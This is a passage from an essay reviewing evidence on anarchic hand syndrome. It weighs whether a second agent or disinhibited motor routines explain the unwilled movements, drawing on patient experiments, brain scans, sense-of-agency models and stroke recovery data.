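SA's left hand showed this reversal by about 850 milliseconds after the hidden arrow. Her right hand, the alien one, never did, and a matching arrow still sped up its responses at 1,050 milliseconds. To test whether chance could explain the difference, McBride and colleagues shuffled the labels on the left hand's responses 100 times. None of the shuffled sets matched the alien hand's pattern.

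This is good evidence of a fault below the level of decisions. SA could not have chosen to cancel a movement prepared by an arrow she hadn't consciously seen, so weak will or a change of mind cannot explain the missing suppression. The finding also makes the disinhibition view more precise than a general appeal to lost control, since the same hand responded unusually strongly to objects and lacked the usual suppression. McBride and colleagues acknowledge that these two abnormalities might be unrelated, and that they would need many more patients to find out.

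A delay of 76 milliseconds is also very different from grabbing something. In the experiment with pictures, the alien hand squeezed when it should have stayed still in only 8 of 512 trials. It did so more often in the arrow experiment, in 62 of 672 trials, especially when the visible arrow appeared on the right side of the screen. These unwanted squeezes are closer to what troubled SA at home, and they fit a hand that reacts to where something is, regardless of what it means. But real objects within reach might affect the hand much more strongly than pictures and arrows do, and nobody has measured the same effects with a cup that SA could seize.

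### Broken glass and a lit candle

Only one of these experiments varied anything like the stakes. Moro and colleagues asked VR, who had both frontal and callosal damage, to keep her hands still with the palms on the table while an examiner moved objects towards her left hand. Half the objects were harmless and half were dangerous. Some formed pairs, such as an intact and a broken glass, an unlit and a lit candle, and a pincushion without and with pins. The other dangerous objects were a knife and a saw.

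VR could not deliberately control the hand, but it still responded to danger. Across 69 trials with harmless objects and 64 with dangerous ones, the hand stayed still significantly more often with the dangerous ones. It never grasped the sharp part of the knife or of the broken glass, and it moved away when the flame came near.

This is some evidence that the consequences of an action can affect an anarchic hand, but it doesn't meet the standard set by Bayne's examples, because the danger was visible in each case. Broken glass offers the hand less to hold than an intact glass, and a moving flame can make anyone pull back without thinking about burns. Moro and colleagues suggest that the motor system was avoiding danger unconsciously, although they don't rule out a role for attention or emotion. VR may also have tried harder to keep still when she saw a knife coming, and they couldn't separate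 her effort from whatever else was controlling the hand.

Another part of the study makes it less likely that the hand was responding to danger as such. When VR watched her hand in a mirror instead of directly, it stayed still more often and touched objects less, although the number of full grasps did not fall significantly. The mirror didn't make the objects more dangerous or less desirable. Moro and colleagues think it weakened the objects' effect on the hand by showing the hand from an unfamiliar angle. If so, how an object looks can affect the hand as much as what the object would do to her.

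VR's deliberate movements also suggest how much her left hand depended on having an object. Moro and colleagues scored her gestures for grip, path, size and timing. When they asked her to mime actions such as using a tool, her left hand scored 55 per cent and her right hand 96 per cent. With real objects, the left hand's score rose to 73 per cent. She also copied meaningless gestures badly with that hand, so the problem was not only that spoken commands failed to reach the right hemisphere. She seemed to know what she was trying to do but could not make the hand carry out the steps. Whoever was directing a hand in this condition would probably have trouble getting it round an obstacle in a new way.

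### When words move the hand

Two observations don't fit the idea that the hand reacts only to objects. In one, which Pacherie reports from a study by Kritikos and colleagues, a man known as MA gripped an examiner's fingers and let go only when ordered to. The fingers were in his hand the whole time and felt the same before and after the order, so the object cannot explain why his grip loosened.

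Pacherie suggests that MA's hand relied too heavily on outside prompts in general, including what other people say. This fits the button-pressing results, as well as the patients Goldberg described who hardly moved of their own accord but obeyed a strong command. But it stretches the idea of a trigger, because an order affects a person through its meaning. If anything a person can understand counts as a trigger, the disinhibition view rules out very little.

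A second agent would explain MA's case fairly well. An agent in his right hemisphere might hear the examiner's order and obey it without knowing about his wish to let go, which had formed in the left. If so, MA should also have been able to release the grip by saying "let go" aloud, because his right hemisphere would hear him. If the examiner's voice worked but his own did not, a defender would have to say that the second agent obeyed only other people.

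A further test would compare the hand's response to an order with its response to a reason. Most people have obeyed the phrase "Let go" since early childhood, and it may trigger release almost as directly as a handle triggers grasping. The examiner could instead say, "My ring is cutting into my finger." Someone who understood and cared would loosen their grip without being told to. If MA's hand opened only at the command, the command was probably working as a trigger, but if the remark about the ring also opened it, the movement would depend on something much more like reasoning.

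The other observation is agonistic dyspraxia, in which one hand carries out an order given to the other. Lavados, Carrasco and colleagues (2002), in *A New Sign of Callosal Disconnection Syndrome*, describe it in their patient EB, a right-handed woman of 40. A bleed had damaged her corpus callosum in three places, and a later scan found no damage elsewhere. About three months afterwards, they asked her to make gestures such as a military salute or the sign of the cross with a specified hand.

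When the examiner named the left hand, the right hand made the gesture in all 17 trials. When the examiner named the right hand, the left made it in 8 of 17, after 2.7 seconds on average. The right hand took 11.2 seconds when it did respond. EB looked intently at the hand that was supposed to move, so she had understood the instruction. If the examiner held the wrong hand down, or EB sat on it, it still started to make the gesture. If nobody specified a hand, she could carry out the order with either. By the following January the wrong hand was responding in only 9 of 34 trials.

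This is hard to explain as a helpful second agent stepping in when the hand that should move is stuck. An agent that understood "salute with your right hand" well enough to salute should also have understood which hand to use, and being held down should have made this clearer. Both hands made unwanted movements, and the problem was worse when the right hand intruded. As in most frontal cases, the hemisphere that moved the hand also controlled speech, so her most frequent unwanted movements came from the side of the brain that we would expect to know they were unwanted.

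A simpler explanation is that the word "salute" prepared the gesture on both sides of her brain, and whichever side was ready first released it. The corpus callosum would normally let the side in charge suppress the other. On this account, the gesture is a routine triggered by a word, which explains why the held hand kept starting it without trying anything else.

Another of EB's symptoms looks more purposeful. When she held an object out of sight in either hand, she could not name it. Her free hand then tended to reach across and grasp the object, and after it did, she could sometimes name it. This reaching was useful, and it resembles the cross-cueing by which one hemisphere passes information to the other. But her free hand also joined in when she was told to make a gesture, where joining in was a mistake. If it joined in whatever the task, it would sometimes help by accident. Lavados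 and colleagues could have tested this by giving her a task in which touching the object with the free hand made naming it harder.

### What brain scans add

Brain imaging might seem a more direct way to find out whether anyone intends the movements. Functional magnetic resonance imaging tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. If planning areas were active during willed movements but inactive during unwilled ones, that would suggest that nobody planned the unwilled ones.

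Assal, Schwartz and Vuilleumier (2007), in *Moving with or without will*, studied a man with damage to the right parietal lobe. When his left hand moved without his willing it, activity increased only in the right primary motor cortex, which sends movement commands to that hand. When he moved the hand deliberately, the premotor cortex and the left inferior frontal gyrus, a region low on the outer side of the frontal lobe, were active as well. They concluded that the motor cortex was no longer controlled by the systems that plan intentional movements.

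Schaefer, Heinze and Galazky (2010), in *Alien Hand Syndrome*, found a wider pattern of brain activity in a 75-year-old man with possible corticobasal degeneration. His left hand would grab his face and not let go, and it gripped harder when he tried to pull it off with his right. During unwilled movements, activity increased in the motor and premotor cortex, the cerebellum, the right inferior frontal gyrus and the precuneus, a region on the inner surface of the parietal lobe. Deliberate movements of the same hand involved many of these areas as well as the supplementary motor area, but not the inferior frontal gyrus. Schaefer and colleagues suggested that the inferior frontal activity came from attempts to stop the hand.

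They also wrote that Assal and colleagues had found the inferior frontal gyrus active only during alien movements, but Assal and colleagues report activity on its left side during willed movements. The two studies' findings therefore differ on when this region is active, as well as on how much of the brain takes part.

The two teams may not have studied the same thing. *A Critical Review of Alien Limb-Related Phenomena* (Di Pietro, Russo and colleagues, 2021) describes the movement that Assal and colleagues scanned as a writhing of the fingers. Schaefer and colleagues scanned a man whose left hand pushed back slightly when an experimenter nudged it every two seconds. Neither team scanned a hand taking food from a plate or undoing a button, and hardly anyone would attribute writhing fingers to a second agent.

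A hand that pushes back whenever something pushes it will grip harder when the other hand tries to remove it, and the person struggling with it would feel this as resistance. Some apparent opposition between the hands may therefore be a simple reaction to pressure, although that could not explain a hand that chooses a different blouse.

Narrow activation, such as Assal and colleagues found, is some evidence that a movement did not come from the usual planning systems. But a scan of one patient can easily miss activity too weak to cross the statistical threshold. The result is even weaker evidence about actions with several steps, which are very unlikely to depend on the primary motor cortex alone.

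Widespread brain activation is weaker evidence of intention than it looks. Di Pietro and colleagues point out that studies of essential tremor, a common condition in which the hands shake, found activity in the same network that produces voluntary movement. Nobody thinks an agent intends the tremor. They also warn that willed and unwilled movements may differ only in how strongly or extensively they activate a single motor network.

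Schaefer and colleagues also used different baselines for the two kinds of movement. They compared unwilled movements of the left hand with touches to the right hand, which did not move, but compared willed movements with rest. The touches to the left hand, the man's surprise and his efforts to resist could all have contributed to the result for unwilled movements but not the one for willed movements. More generally, activity in a region could reflect planning a movement, noticing it or trying to stop it, and we cannot tell which from its location.

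### How the patients compare

The experiments support different conclusions for different kinds of damage. The table lists both frontal damage and corticobasal disease under grasping hands because patients with either may grab whatever is near.

| Test | Grasping hands | Frontal and callosal damage | Callosal damage alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| New means when blocked | Not tested | Not tested | EB's wrong hand started the same gesture when held down |
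| Persistence without the object | Repeated actions, but with objects still present | The draughts player's hand repeated its move, with the board still in view | Not tested |
| Stakes and new information | Not tested | VR's hand avoided visible dangers | Not tested |
| Signs of a trigger | Handles, familiarity and nearness | Objects near the hand | An order meant for the other hand |

The evidence on grasping hands clearly favors the disinhibition view. Its supporters predicted that handles and nearness would affect the hand's responses and that automatic suppression would fail, and the results matched these predictions. Nobody has properly tested whether these hands pursue ends, but nothing they did in the experiments suggests that they do.

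The callosal cases are much less settled. EB's behaviour fits a triggered routine better than a rival plan, but she is one patient, and obeying an order to salute is not much like choosing clothes. Her wrong hand also helped with the instructed action, whereas opposition between the hands is what most suggests a second agent. It would be a mistake to apply results from SA or ES, whose hands did not fight each other in these experiments, to the patient with two blouses.

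The man whose left hand repeated a move at draughts is not a purely callosal case either, since *Anarchy in the brain* (Pacella, Bertagnoli and colleagues, 2024) cites the report on him as an example of damage to both the inner frontal lobe and the corpus callosum. Grasping objects and opposing the other hand can also occur separately. Of the three patients whom Pacella and colleagues followed, one had a hand that groped for and grasped objects but never opposed the other hand, and another had conflict between her hands without any groping. We therefore need separate experiments on opposition, even in patients who also grasp.

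Some of the missing tests would be easy to run. An examiner could put a clear plastic bowl over a cup and see whether the hand lifted the bowl or kept bumping against it, then put the cup in a drawer while the patient watched. To test whether stakes affect the hand, the examiner could use identical cups and tell the patient that one contained something harmful, or offer a reward for leaving one alone. The patient must not deliberately restrain the hand during these tests, and the examiner would need to repeat them with the patient reaching on purpose, to check that the obstacle and the warning worked as intended.

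Brain scans could be more informative if researchers recorded real grabs. They could compare an unwanted grasp of a cup with a deliberate grasp of the same cup by the same hand, and with a case where the patient managed to restrain the hand. This would help separate brain activity that produces the movement from activity that resists it, though it would not by itself reveal an intention.

For callosal patients, a board game would be a better test than a cup. Suppose the left hand makes a move at draughts and the right hand takes it back. Before the left hand can move again, the examiner rearranges a few pieces so that the old move is still legal but would now lose the game. A hand that was only repeating its last move would make the same move again. If the left hand reliably chose a good new move instead, while the patient objected and had a different move in mind, a triggered routine would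 be a very poor explanation.

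## What patients' disowning of the movements shows

Patients often say that an anarchic hand has a mind of its own. They may say this because they see the hand do something organised, don't feel that they are doing it, and find this the obvious way to describe it. They would then be reporting a missing sense of agency and guessing at the cause. The remark would be direct evidence of a second agent only if it described something they had detected.

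Many patients who feel that a limb is foreign don't report that someone else is controlling it, even when asked. In *Alien limb in the corticobasal syndrome*, Lewis-Smith, Wolpe and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people with this degenerative condition thirteen questions. Fifteen said that the limb sometimes felt as if it did not belong to them, but only five said that someone else seemed to be controlling it. At least ten people therefore found the limb foreign without feeling that anyone else was moving it. The figures are weaker evidence about callosal patients, since only five of the 30 reported that one hand interfered with the other.

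People with schizophrenia who feel that another agent moves them tend to talk differently from anarchic hand patients. Mylopoulos's *A Cognitive Account of Agentive Awareness* quotes one who complained, "My grandfather hypnotized me and now he moves my foot up and down." Anarchic hand patients blame the hand. Pacherie points out that they do not blame the CIA, a computer or the examiner. One patient whom Mylopoulos quotes did not blame even the hand, and admitted to knowing perfectly well who was making the movement. "It just doesn't feel like me," the patient said.

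### Comparing a prediction with the result

To explain what such patients lack, we need an account of where the sense of agency normally comes from. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* lists the comparator model as one of the two most influential theories. The model is based on research on how the brain controls movement.

Suppose you decide to pick up a glass 30 centimetres to the right of your hand. Your motor system works out a command for your arm muscles. It also uses a copy of that command to predict what you will see and feel, because correcting the reach only after feedback arrived would be slow. It might predict that your hand will have moved 20 centimetres after half a second. If your eyes and joints then indicate 19 centimetres, the prediction is off by 1. If errors of up to 2 centimetres are normal, the movement feels like your own.

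Now suppose someone bumps your elbow, and after half a second your hand has moved 27 centimetres instead of the predicted 20. The mismatch is 7 centimetres, and you feel that something has pushed you. If you relax your arm and a friend moves it 20 centimetres, you have issued no command and predicted no movement, so the mismatch is the full 20 centimetres.

Tickling provides some of the evidence for this model. Most people can't tickle themselves, apparently because the brain dampens sensations it has predicted. The dampening is stronger the more closely the touch matches the prediction in time and place. It is weaker in patients with schizophrenia who feel that an outside force controls them, and these patients can tickle themselves.

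The model does not explain the anarchic hand well. Mrs GP's hand reached accurately for the fish bones, closed around them and carried them to her mouth. Her motor system must have been issuing commands, and the hand's accuracy suggests that the system also predicted the movement well. In the terms of the example, it predicted about 20 centimetres and the hand moved about 20 centimetres. According to the model, she should therefore have felt that she was making the movement. Pacherie and Mylopoulos both make this objection.

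After damage to the corpus callosum, the right hemisphere might well issue a command and register the match while the left hemisphere, which controls speech, never receives a copy. The speaker would then see the left hand make a movement she had not predicted. A defender of two agents could use this to rescue the model, but the same thing would happen if the right hemisphere were only running a routine, because routines need commands too. The missing copy also can't explain why frontal patients disown an anarchic right hand, which the speaking hemisphere itself controls.

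*Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* attributes this sense to goals instead. That would explain Mrs GP's dismay, since she had no wish to eat fish bones. But Lhermitte's patient with utilization behaviour had no use for a third pair of glasses either, and put them on without any sign of surprise.

### Making sense of one's own behaviour

According to the narrator model, our sense of agency comes from interpreting our own actions much as we interpret other people's, by finding beliefs and desires that would make sense of them. For example, you notice that you have walked into the kitchen, remember that you were hungry and conclude that you came for food.

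Pacherie collects evidence that people too readily explain their actions as intended. Young children who achieve something by luck say they meant to do it. Split-brain patients invent reasons for actions that their right hemisphere produced. People who carry out a hypnotist's suggestion often give elaborate reasons of their own for doing so.

If people so readily take credit for actions, it is strange that patients with anarchic hand refuse it. Mrs GP could have told herself that she wanted some ice cream. Patients with utilization behaviour do justify their actions, for example by saying they thought the doctor wanted them to use the objects. Defenders of a narrator model have to explain why these patients justify their actions while patients with anarchic hand disown theirs.

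Pacherie considers several explanations for why patients with anarchic hand disown the hand's movements while patients with utilization behaviour make excuses for theirs. The two groups might have differed in temperament before they fell ill, but there is no reason why people inclined to disown things should all have developed the same syndrome. Brain damage might have impaired self-interpretation in the anarchic hand patients, but that would not easily explain why they disown the actions of only one hand. It is more plausible that the damage impaired self-interpretation in the patients with utilization behaviour. They give oddly impersonal excuses, saying that it seemed the thing to do, whereas split-brain patients usually mention a wish of their own.

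This suggests a way to combine the two models. Comparators would produce a faint sense of agency for every well-executed movement, which the person would then confirm or reject through self-interpretation. Anarchic hand patients would reject it because the movement makes no sense to them, while patients with utilization behaviour would have lost the ability to reject it.

Pacherie doesn't think this is enough, because healthy people notice actions that make no sense to them and still don't disown them. A driver who heads for the office on a Saturday thinks "I've gone the wrong way", although the turn conflicts with the driver's plans. Conversely, one of Feinberg's patients complained that his anarchic right hand did things before he had intended to do them, even though the movements fitted his plans and he could easily have made sense of them as his own.

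*The Phenomenology of Agency* (Bayne, 2008) mentions a patient who is even harder to explain. He had utilization behaviour in his right hand and an anarchic left hand, but only the left hand's actions troubled him. A general loss of the ability to interpret himself can't explain this difference, since the same person was interpreting both hands.

### The feeling of willing something

Pacherie adds a third mechanism, in the system that carries out intentions we form ourselves. It gives willed actions a feeling of urge or effort that movements triggered by objects lack. Two kinds of experiment support this. In one, surgeons electrically stimulated the supplementary motor area, and some patients felt an urge to move but did not move. In the other, people pressed a key when they heard a sound and reported when they had pressed it. Magnetic pulses over the primary motor cortex delayed the movement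 a lot but delayed people's awareness of it much less. Pulses over the supplementary motor area delayed the movement much less but awareness more.

On this account, patients with utilization behaviour have lost the ability to form intentions of their own. Lhermitte noticed that they were inert and apathetic when nothing around them prompted an action. Without intentions of their own, they can't experience any action as unwilled. Anarchic hand patients still form intentions but cannot carry them out with the affected hand, so, in Pacherie's words, "they experience their will as powerless".

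Pacherie's account explains the frustration of anarchic hand patients better than either of the other models, but Bayne's patient is a problem for it as well. He objected to what his left hand did, so he could still form intentions, yet he accepted what his right hand did. Pacherie would have to say that a person can lose the ability to will actions with one hand and keep it for the other. That is possible, since the damage may differ between the hemispheres, but it is a narrower loss than the general apathy Lhermitte described.

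The explanation is also neutral about second agents. Someone whose arm a stronger person was holding would experience her will as powerless too.

Mylopoulos traces the sense of agency to the intention that starts an action. When you intend to do something now, you nearly always succeed, so you acquire the habit of thinking that you are doing it as soon as you intend it. This thought is usually unconscious, but it makes you aware of acting. It doesn't need feedback to arise, though feedback can cancel it by showing that you have failed.

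Libet's experiments support this last claim. On average, people placed the start of their movement 86 milliseconds before their muscles became active, when there was nothing yet to feel. Mylopoulos also mentions Ian Waterman, who at 19 lost all sense of touch and position below the neck and learned to control his body by watching it. He still seems to know when he is acting, but the evidence from his case is mixed. When he retold a cartoon while blindfolded, he made fourteen gestures before he remarked that he was starting to use his hands. Mylopoulos replies that people often make such gestures without being aware of them.

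This account makes sense of two opposite disorders. In one, an anarchic hand moves without the patient intending it, and she doesn't feel that she is acting. In the other, people with a paralysed arm insist that they have just raised it. They seem to intend the movement. When researchers asked such patients to draw lines with the good hand and circles with the paralysed one, the lines came out as ovals, as happens when healthy people draw with both hands.

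Patients with anarchic hand may be unaware that the hand is moving. One patient, JC, was turning the pages of a magazine with his left hand when an examiner touched his right fingers with a pen. The right hand followed the pen to a foot above the table, and JC did not notice.

Bayne objects that a patient might reason that the movements must be her own, since nobody else is making them, without feeling that she is making them. Mylopoulos answers that the thought produces awareness of acting only if it arises directly from an intention, and not if the patient infers it from observing herself.

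If Mylopoulos is right, it is harder to hold that patients unconsciously will the hand's movements. On this account, the intentions behind everyday actions are often unconscious but still make us aware of acting. A patient who unconsciously intended to unbutton her shirt should therefore be aware that she was unbuttoning it. Defenders of unconscious will would have to add that the brain damage also stops such intentions from producing the usual thought that one is acting. The account does not count against a second agent in the same way, because that agent's intention would produce the thought in that agent, and the speaking patient would know nothing about it.

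### A willed movement that did not feel willed

The sense of agency can also fail when it is clear who is moving. In *Anarchic hand with abnormal agency following right inferior parietal lobe damage*, Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues studied LX, a right-handed woman of 26 who had had a bleed in her right parietal lobe. Her left arm pulled her hair, seemed to strangle her at night and took food out of her shopping trolley. She could not feel the position of her left fingers, wrist or elbow.

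LX and eight healthy people each put their left hand through a curtain and watched a life-size video of it for 90 seconds at a time. In one condition, they raised and lowered the index finger and saw it move. In another, they moved the finger while a recording showed the hand at rest. In a third, they kept still while a recording showed the finger moving. In the fourth, the experimenter raised the finger with a string. After each condition, the participants rated statements about the experience from −3 (strong disagreement) to +3.

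When the healthy people moved the finger and saw it move, they felt strongly that they were in control. LX did not, and none of her agency scores in the experiment was higher than +1. Yet she had meant to raise the finger, it had gone up, and the screen had shown this. Nobody would suggest that a second agent had raised it. A person's own movement can therefore feel as if it isn't theirs, so the lack of a feeling of control is poor evidence that someone else is acting.

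This result is hard for Mylopoulos's account to explain, since LX had the intention and saw it succeed. Jenkinson and colleagues think the damaged region normally helps monitor intentions and predictions. If so, the comparator model may explain posterior cases better than frontal ones. Pacherie allows for something similar, because the parietal lobe seems to be involved in predicting movements.

The evidence is limited, though, because the agency score combined only two statements, and people may have taken "control" to mean either that they could control the hand or that they were controlling it. LX may also have guessed because she lacked sensation. When the video was false, she rated her agency slightly higher than the healthy people did, which fits guessing. The experiment also covered only movements she made on request, not the ones that frightened her.

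LX's answers about ownership varied with how she was asked. In interviews she never denied that the arm was hers, but on the rating scale she never rated her ownership of it above −1. Most published cases record only what a patient happened to say to a doctor, so they may miss this kind of difference.

### Whether disowning has its own cause in the brain

Patients with damage in different parts of the brain also disown their movements. In *Lesion Network Localization of Free Will*, Darby, Joutsa and colleagues looked for something these places have in common. They took 50 published cases in which a stroke had caused movements that the patient denied being responsible for, and traced the damage in each onto a standard map of the brain. Then they used scans of 1,000 healthy people to find which other regions were usually active in step with each damaged spot.

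The damage was scattered over the frontal and parietal lobes, the corpus callosum and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. But in 45 of the 50 cases, the damaged area had links to the precuneus, in the parietal lobe. Damage that causes hemichorea, involuntary movements on one side of the body, had weaker links to the precuneus. Darby and colleagues chose this comparison because people with hemichorea still feel responsible for their movements. The difference suggests that disowning a movement has a cause in addition to whatever makes the limb move.

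Other researchers now dispute the method. A team led by Martijn van den Heuvel analysed more than 200 studies that used it and found nearly the same network for very different disorders, according to VU Amsterdam's *Fundamental concerns about widely used method for mapping brain disorders* (2026). Even randomly generated brain changes produced the same general patterns, because every study uses the same standard map of connections. Defenders of the method reply that comparing one condition with another can isolate what is specific to each, as Askham reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (2026). Van den Heuvel doubts that extra tests can solve the problem.

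Darby and colleagues did make such a comparison, and the precuneus is not among the regions that The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* lists as turning up repeatedly. Their result is therefore more credible than the figure of 45 out of 50 alone would make it, but it is still uncertain.

Even a secure result would not settle whether the patients are right to disown the movements. Darby and colleagues acknowledge that someone who denies responsibility for an involuntary movement may have a healthy sense of agency. People with hemichorea, who accept responsibility for movements they did not choose, could instead be the ones whose sense of agency is disturbed.

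### Talking to the hand

Some patients treat the hand as a person. Mrs GP pleaded with hers, and Levine and Rinn's patient talked to hers to make it behave. LX never treated her arm as a person, but she described it as closing doors and picking up pens by itself.

Such behaviour also occurs when the limb can't move. Mark notes that some people personify an immobile limb and even punish it physically. *Identification, recognition and misidentification syndromes* describes patients who speak of a paralysed hand with scorn or hatred, or as if it were part of another person. These limbs do nothing that a second agent could explain, so estrangement from a part of the body, or anger at it, seems to be enough to make patients treat it this way.

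Case reports may also make personification look more common than it is. *Alien Hand Syndrome Unveiled in a Patient* cites Doody and Jankovic's description of the syndrome, which includes personification of the affected part. A doctor who relies on this description is more likely to diagnose the syndrome in patients who talk about the hand as if it were a person. Researchers also disagree about what personification means. Jenkinson and colleagues cite some who take it as a sign that the patient has lost the sense of owning the hand, and others who think the patient has lost only the sense of agency.

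### Whether two agents could notice each other

A patient might not know if a second agent shared their body. Schechter's case for counting a split-brain patient as one person relies on the claim that the two agents, R and L, cannot tell themselves apart. A post on *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains* explains this in terms of self-distinction, the basic ability to tell oneself apart from others.

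You normally tell yourself apart from other people by means of your body. You can feel its position without looking, and it moves when you decide that it should, whereas you know about other bodies only by perceiving them. R and L can each use this method to distinguish the patient from a nurse, but not to distinguish themselves from each other, because both feel and move the same body. Either could work out that the other existed only by reasoning from a theory.

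This would explain why split-brain patients say "I must have done it unconsciously" and never "She did it". Schechter asks how out of control you would have to feel before you concluded that a second thinker was literally sharing your body. People who keep giving up a drug and taking it again within hours ask what is wrong with them instead of drawing that conclusion. Split-brain patients can also blame anything odd they do on their years of seizures and their brain operation.

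So patients' failure to mention a second agent doesn't count against there being one. But the argument also weakens the testimony of patients who do mention one. If one agent can't detect the other in the usual way, a patient who says that somebody else is in her hand has probably inferred it from what the hand did. Goldstein's patient, who spoke of an evil spirit, had just pulled her own hand off her throat.

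How readily people make that inference may depend on their personality. In a comment on the post, Luke Roelofs points out that some people readily accept that another intelligence is moving their body, as Ouija board users do, and that we would expect some split-brain patients to be like this. Two patients with the same damage might then describe the same movement differently.

Schechter's argument assumes that both agents have much the same access to the whole body, so it is less convincing for patients whose hand regularly moves against their intentions. A woman who can move her right hand at will, but has to look at her left hand to find out what it is doing, relates to her left hand somewhat as she does to another person's hand. This gives her some of the ordinary grounds for distinguishing herself from whoever is moving it, but she would have the same grounds if nobody were moving it.

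Patients' reports therefore give little support to either side. If one patient's right hemisphere meant to undo a button, and another patient's hand undid one by running an automatic routine, both patients would find the button undone, have no experience of undoing it, and might well say that the hand had a mind of its own.

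## What lesion site and recovery show

If losing the corpus callosum can leave two agents in one body, damage to that structure alone should be enough to cause conflict between the hands. The hands might stop fighting within weeks, but both agents would remain, so tests years later should still find two separate sets of decisions. On the disinhibition view, damage to the inner wall of the frontal lobe should matter most, and the patient should regain control of the hand as the brain recovers its ability to suppress unwanted movements. Goldberg's version adds that the worst cases should have both kinds of damage, because an intact corpus callosum would let the healthy supplementary motor area compensate for the damaged one. Bayne's view makes no prediction about the site, because it concerns whether anyone wills the movement, regardless of what triggers it.

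### A hand that still grasped after eighteen months

Cardile, Campana and colleagues (2025), in *Post‑stroke disorders of ownership and agency, alien/anarchic hand syndrome*, followed a right-handed woman of 68 after a stroke in the area supplied by the anterior cerebral artery. Four weeks later, her left hand was seizing objects, groping at her clothes and bed linen, and sometimes opposing her right hand. On one occasion she began to strangle herself, and immediately reported that her left hand had acted against her will. She always recognised the hand as hers, though she would hold it down or talk to it as if it were another person.

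The stroke had damaged her corpus callosum from front to back, the right cingulate gyrus (a fold just above it), and part of the inner frontal wall above that. When she felt an object with her left hand without seeing it, she could describe its size and temperature but could not name it. She had no such trouble with her right hand. This pattern is a standard sign that touch information from the left hand no longer reaches the hemisphere that controls speech.

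Eighteen months after the stroke, the hand still occasionally grasped things against her will during meals. She could only partly stop it. She needed help with buttons, shoelaces and delicate objects, and she still could not name things by touch with that hand. She no longer tended to overlook things on her left, as she had at four weeks.

Cardile and colleagues describe conflict between the patient's hands at the first examination but not at the second. If the conflict had really stopped, it did so while two other problems remained. Her hemispheres still did not share what the left hand felt, which suggests that conflict can end even when a disconnection persists. She also kept grasping, which damage to the frontal lobe would explain. Someone who believes there were two agents could say they had reached a truce, but that would not explain the grasping.

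Cardile and colleagues also estimated which pathways the stroke had cut by mapping the damage onto an atlas of connections in healthy brains. These pathways included the corpus callosum and the frontal aslant tract, which helps to start voluntary movements. They conclude that a lasting anarchic hand involves a wider breakdown in movement control, not just a separation of the hemispheres. However, the atlas only shows what damage in that place would cut in a typical brain, so it cannot establish which fibres this woman had left.

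### Forty-two stroke patients

Cardile and colleagues then searched the literature for similar patients. They kept 33 reports from 2,601 records, covering 42 right-handed people whose strokes had left them with uncontrollable hand actions. The corpus callosum was damaged in 33 of these patients, but only seven had damage confined to it. Thirty-four still recognised the hand as their own.

Cardile and colleagues conclude that lasting symptoms almost always occur with damage to both the corpus callosum and the frontal lobe, and that symptoms from callosal damage alone usually clear up. Their case-by-case data support this less well than their wording suggests. The table below sorts the 42 patients by damage and outcome, counting the cingulate gyrus as part of the inner frontal wall. It follows their rule of counting a full recovery as final whenever it happened, but counting symptoms as lasting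 only if the patient still had them at least six months after the stroke.

| Damage | Patients | Recovered fully | Symptoms at six months or later | Not recovered when last seen, before six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus callosum alone | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Corpus callosum and inner frontal wall | 25 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Corpus callosum and parieto-occipital area | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Corpus callosum spared | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

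There is only weak evidence that combined callosal and frontal damage makes symptoms last. Doctors followed only 15 patients past six months, and 11 of them (73 per cent) had combined damage. Symptoms lasted in 13 of the 15, and nine of those 13 (69 per cent) had combined damage, so it was no more common among them than in the whole group. (Cardile and colleagues' text lists eleven rather than nine, but two of those also appear among the patients with callosal damage alone, which is where their table puts them.) The only two patients who recovered fully both had combined damage.

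The early recoveries give the conclusion a little more support. Three patients with callosal damage alone had recovered within three months. Among patients whose final outcome is known, three of five with callosal damage alone recovered, compared with five of 14 with combined damage. But if the site of the damage made no difference to recovery, a gap at least this large in favour of the callosal group would still occur by chance about one time in three. It is also uncertain who belongs in that group, because one woman described in the text as having purely callosal damage has two damaged sites marked in the table.

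Cardile and colleagues count one of the three early recoveries, the construction worker, as recovered at two months, but he began getting stuck on the stairs as the conflict between his hands faded. That makes him one of the most important patients in the review for testing whether a division remains after the hands stop conflicting, and classing him as recovered hides his trouble on the stairs.

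Three of Cardile and colleagues' seven patients with callosal damage alone had lost the sense of owning the hand, compared with one of the 25 with combined damage. This is also surprising, because they write that callosal damage alone tends to spare that sense. One of the three is EB, the woman who carried out orders with the wrong hand, and her experience can't be recorded simply as ownership lost or kept. According to Aboitiz and colleagues, she felt a small extra hand on the back of her left hand. She called it "the bad one" and felt that it made her real left hand work against her right.

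Della Sala holds that damage to the inner frontal wall is enough to cause an anarchic hand, and that the chronic forms occur with such damage. Only two of the review's 42 patients had frontal damage alone. One recovered within two months, and doctors last saw the other five weeks after her stroke. The review therefore contains no lasting case from frontal damage alone, which fits Goldberg's version of disinhibition better than Della Sala's. But because one artery supplies both regions, strokes will often damage them together even if damage to only one causes the symptoms.

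A review of people who have a syndrome also cannot show how often the damage causes it. Mark cites a hospital that, over 11 years, saw 157 patients with strokes in the corpus callosum. Five of them (3 per cent) had an alien hand. This low rate is only weak evidence against the prediction that callosal damage alone produces conflict, because many strokes leave part of the corpus callosum intact. Patients whose surgeons have cut all of it provide a fairer test.

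### After the surgeon's cut

The prediction fits the evidence fairly well after a complete cut. Aboitiz and colleagues report that most such patients have at least some conflict between their hands soon after the operation. In *Self-Consciousness and “Split” Brains*, Schechter describes this early period, which lasts for days, weeks or months. Patients may at first be mute, and later unable to carry out spoken commands with the left hand. Some say the hand does things they don't want, though they know it is theirs.

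It is less clear how long the conflict lasts. Aboitiz and colleagues write that it rarely if ever persists. According to Schechter, however, patients often go on complaining of trouble with the left hand, which unbuttons a shirt they are buttoning, pushes away the paper they are reading, or takes things off supermarket shelves that they don't intend to buy. Taking things off shelves is more like the grasping of frontal patients than like opposition between the hands, since the right hand need not be doing anything.

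*Neuropsychiatric Observations on Behavioral Consequences of Corpus Callosum Section for Seizure Control* (Ferguson, Rayport and Corrie, 1985) also describes lasting indecision over dressing and breakfast. To attribute this indecision to the cut itself, we would need to compare the study's six patients with people who had equally severe epilepsy but a different brain operation. If the comparison group had no such trouble, the case for competing intentions would be much stronger.

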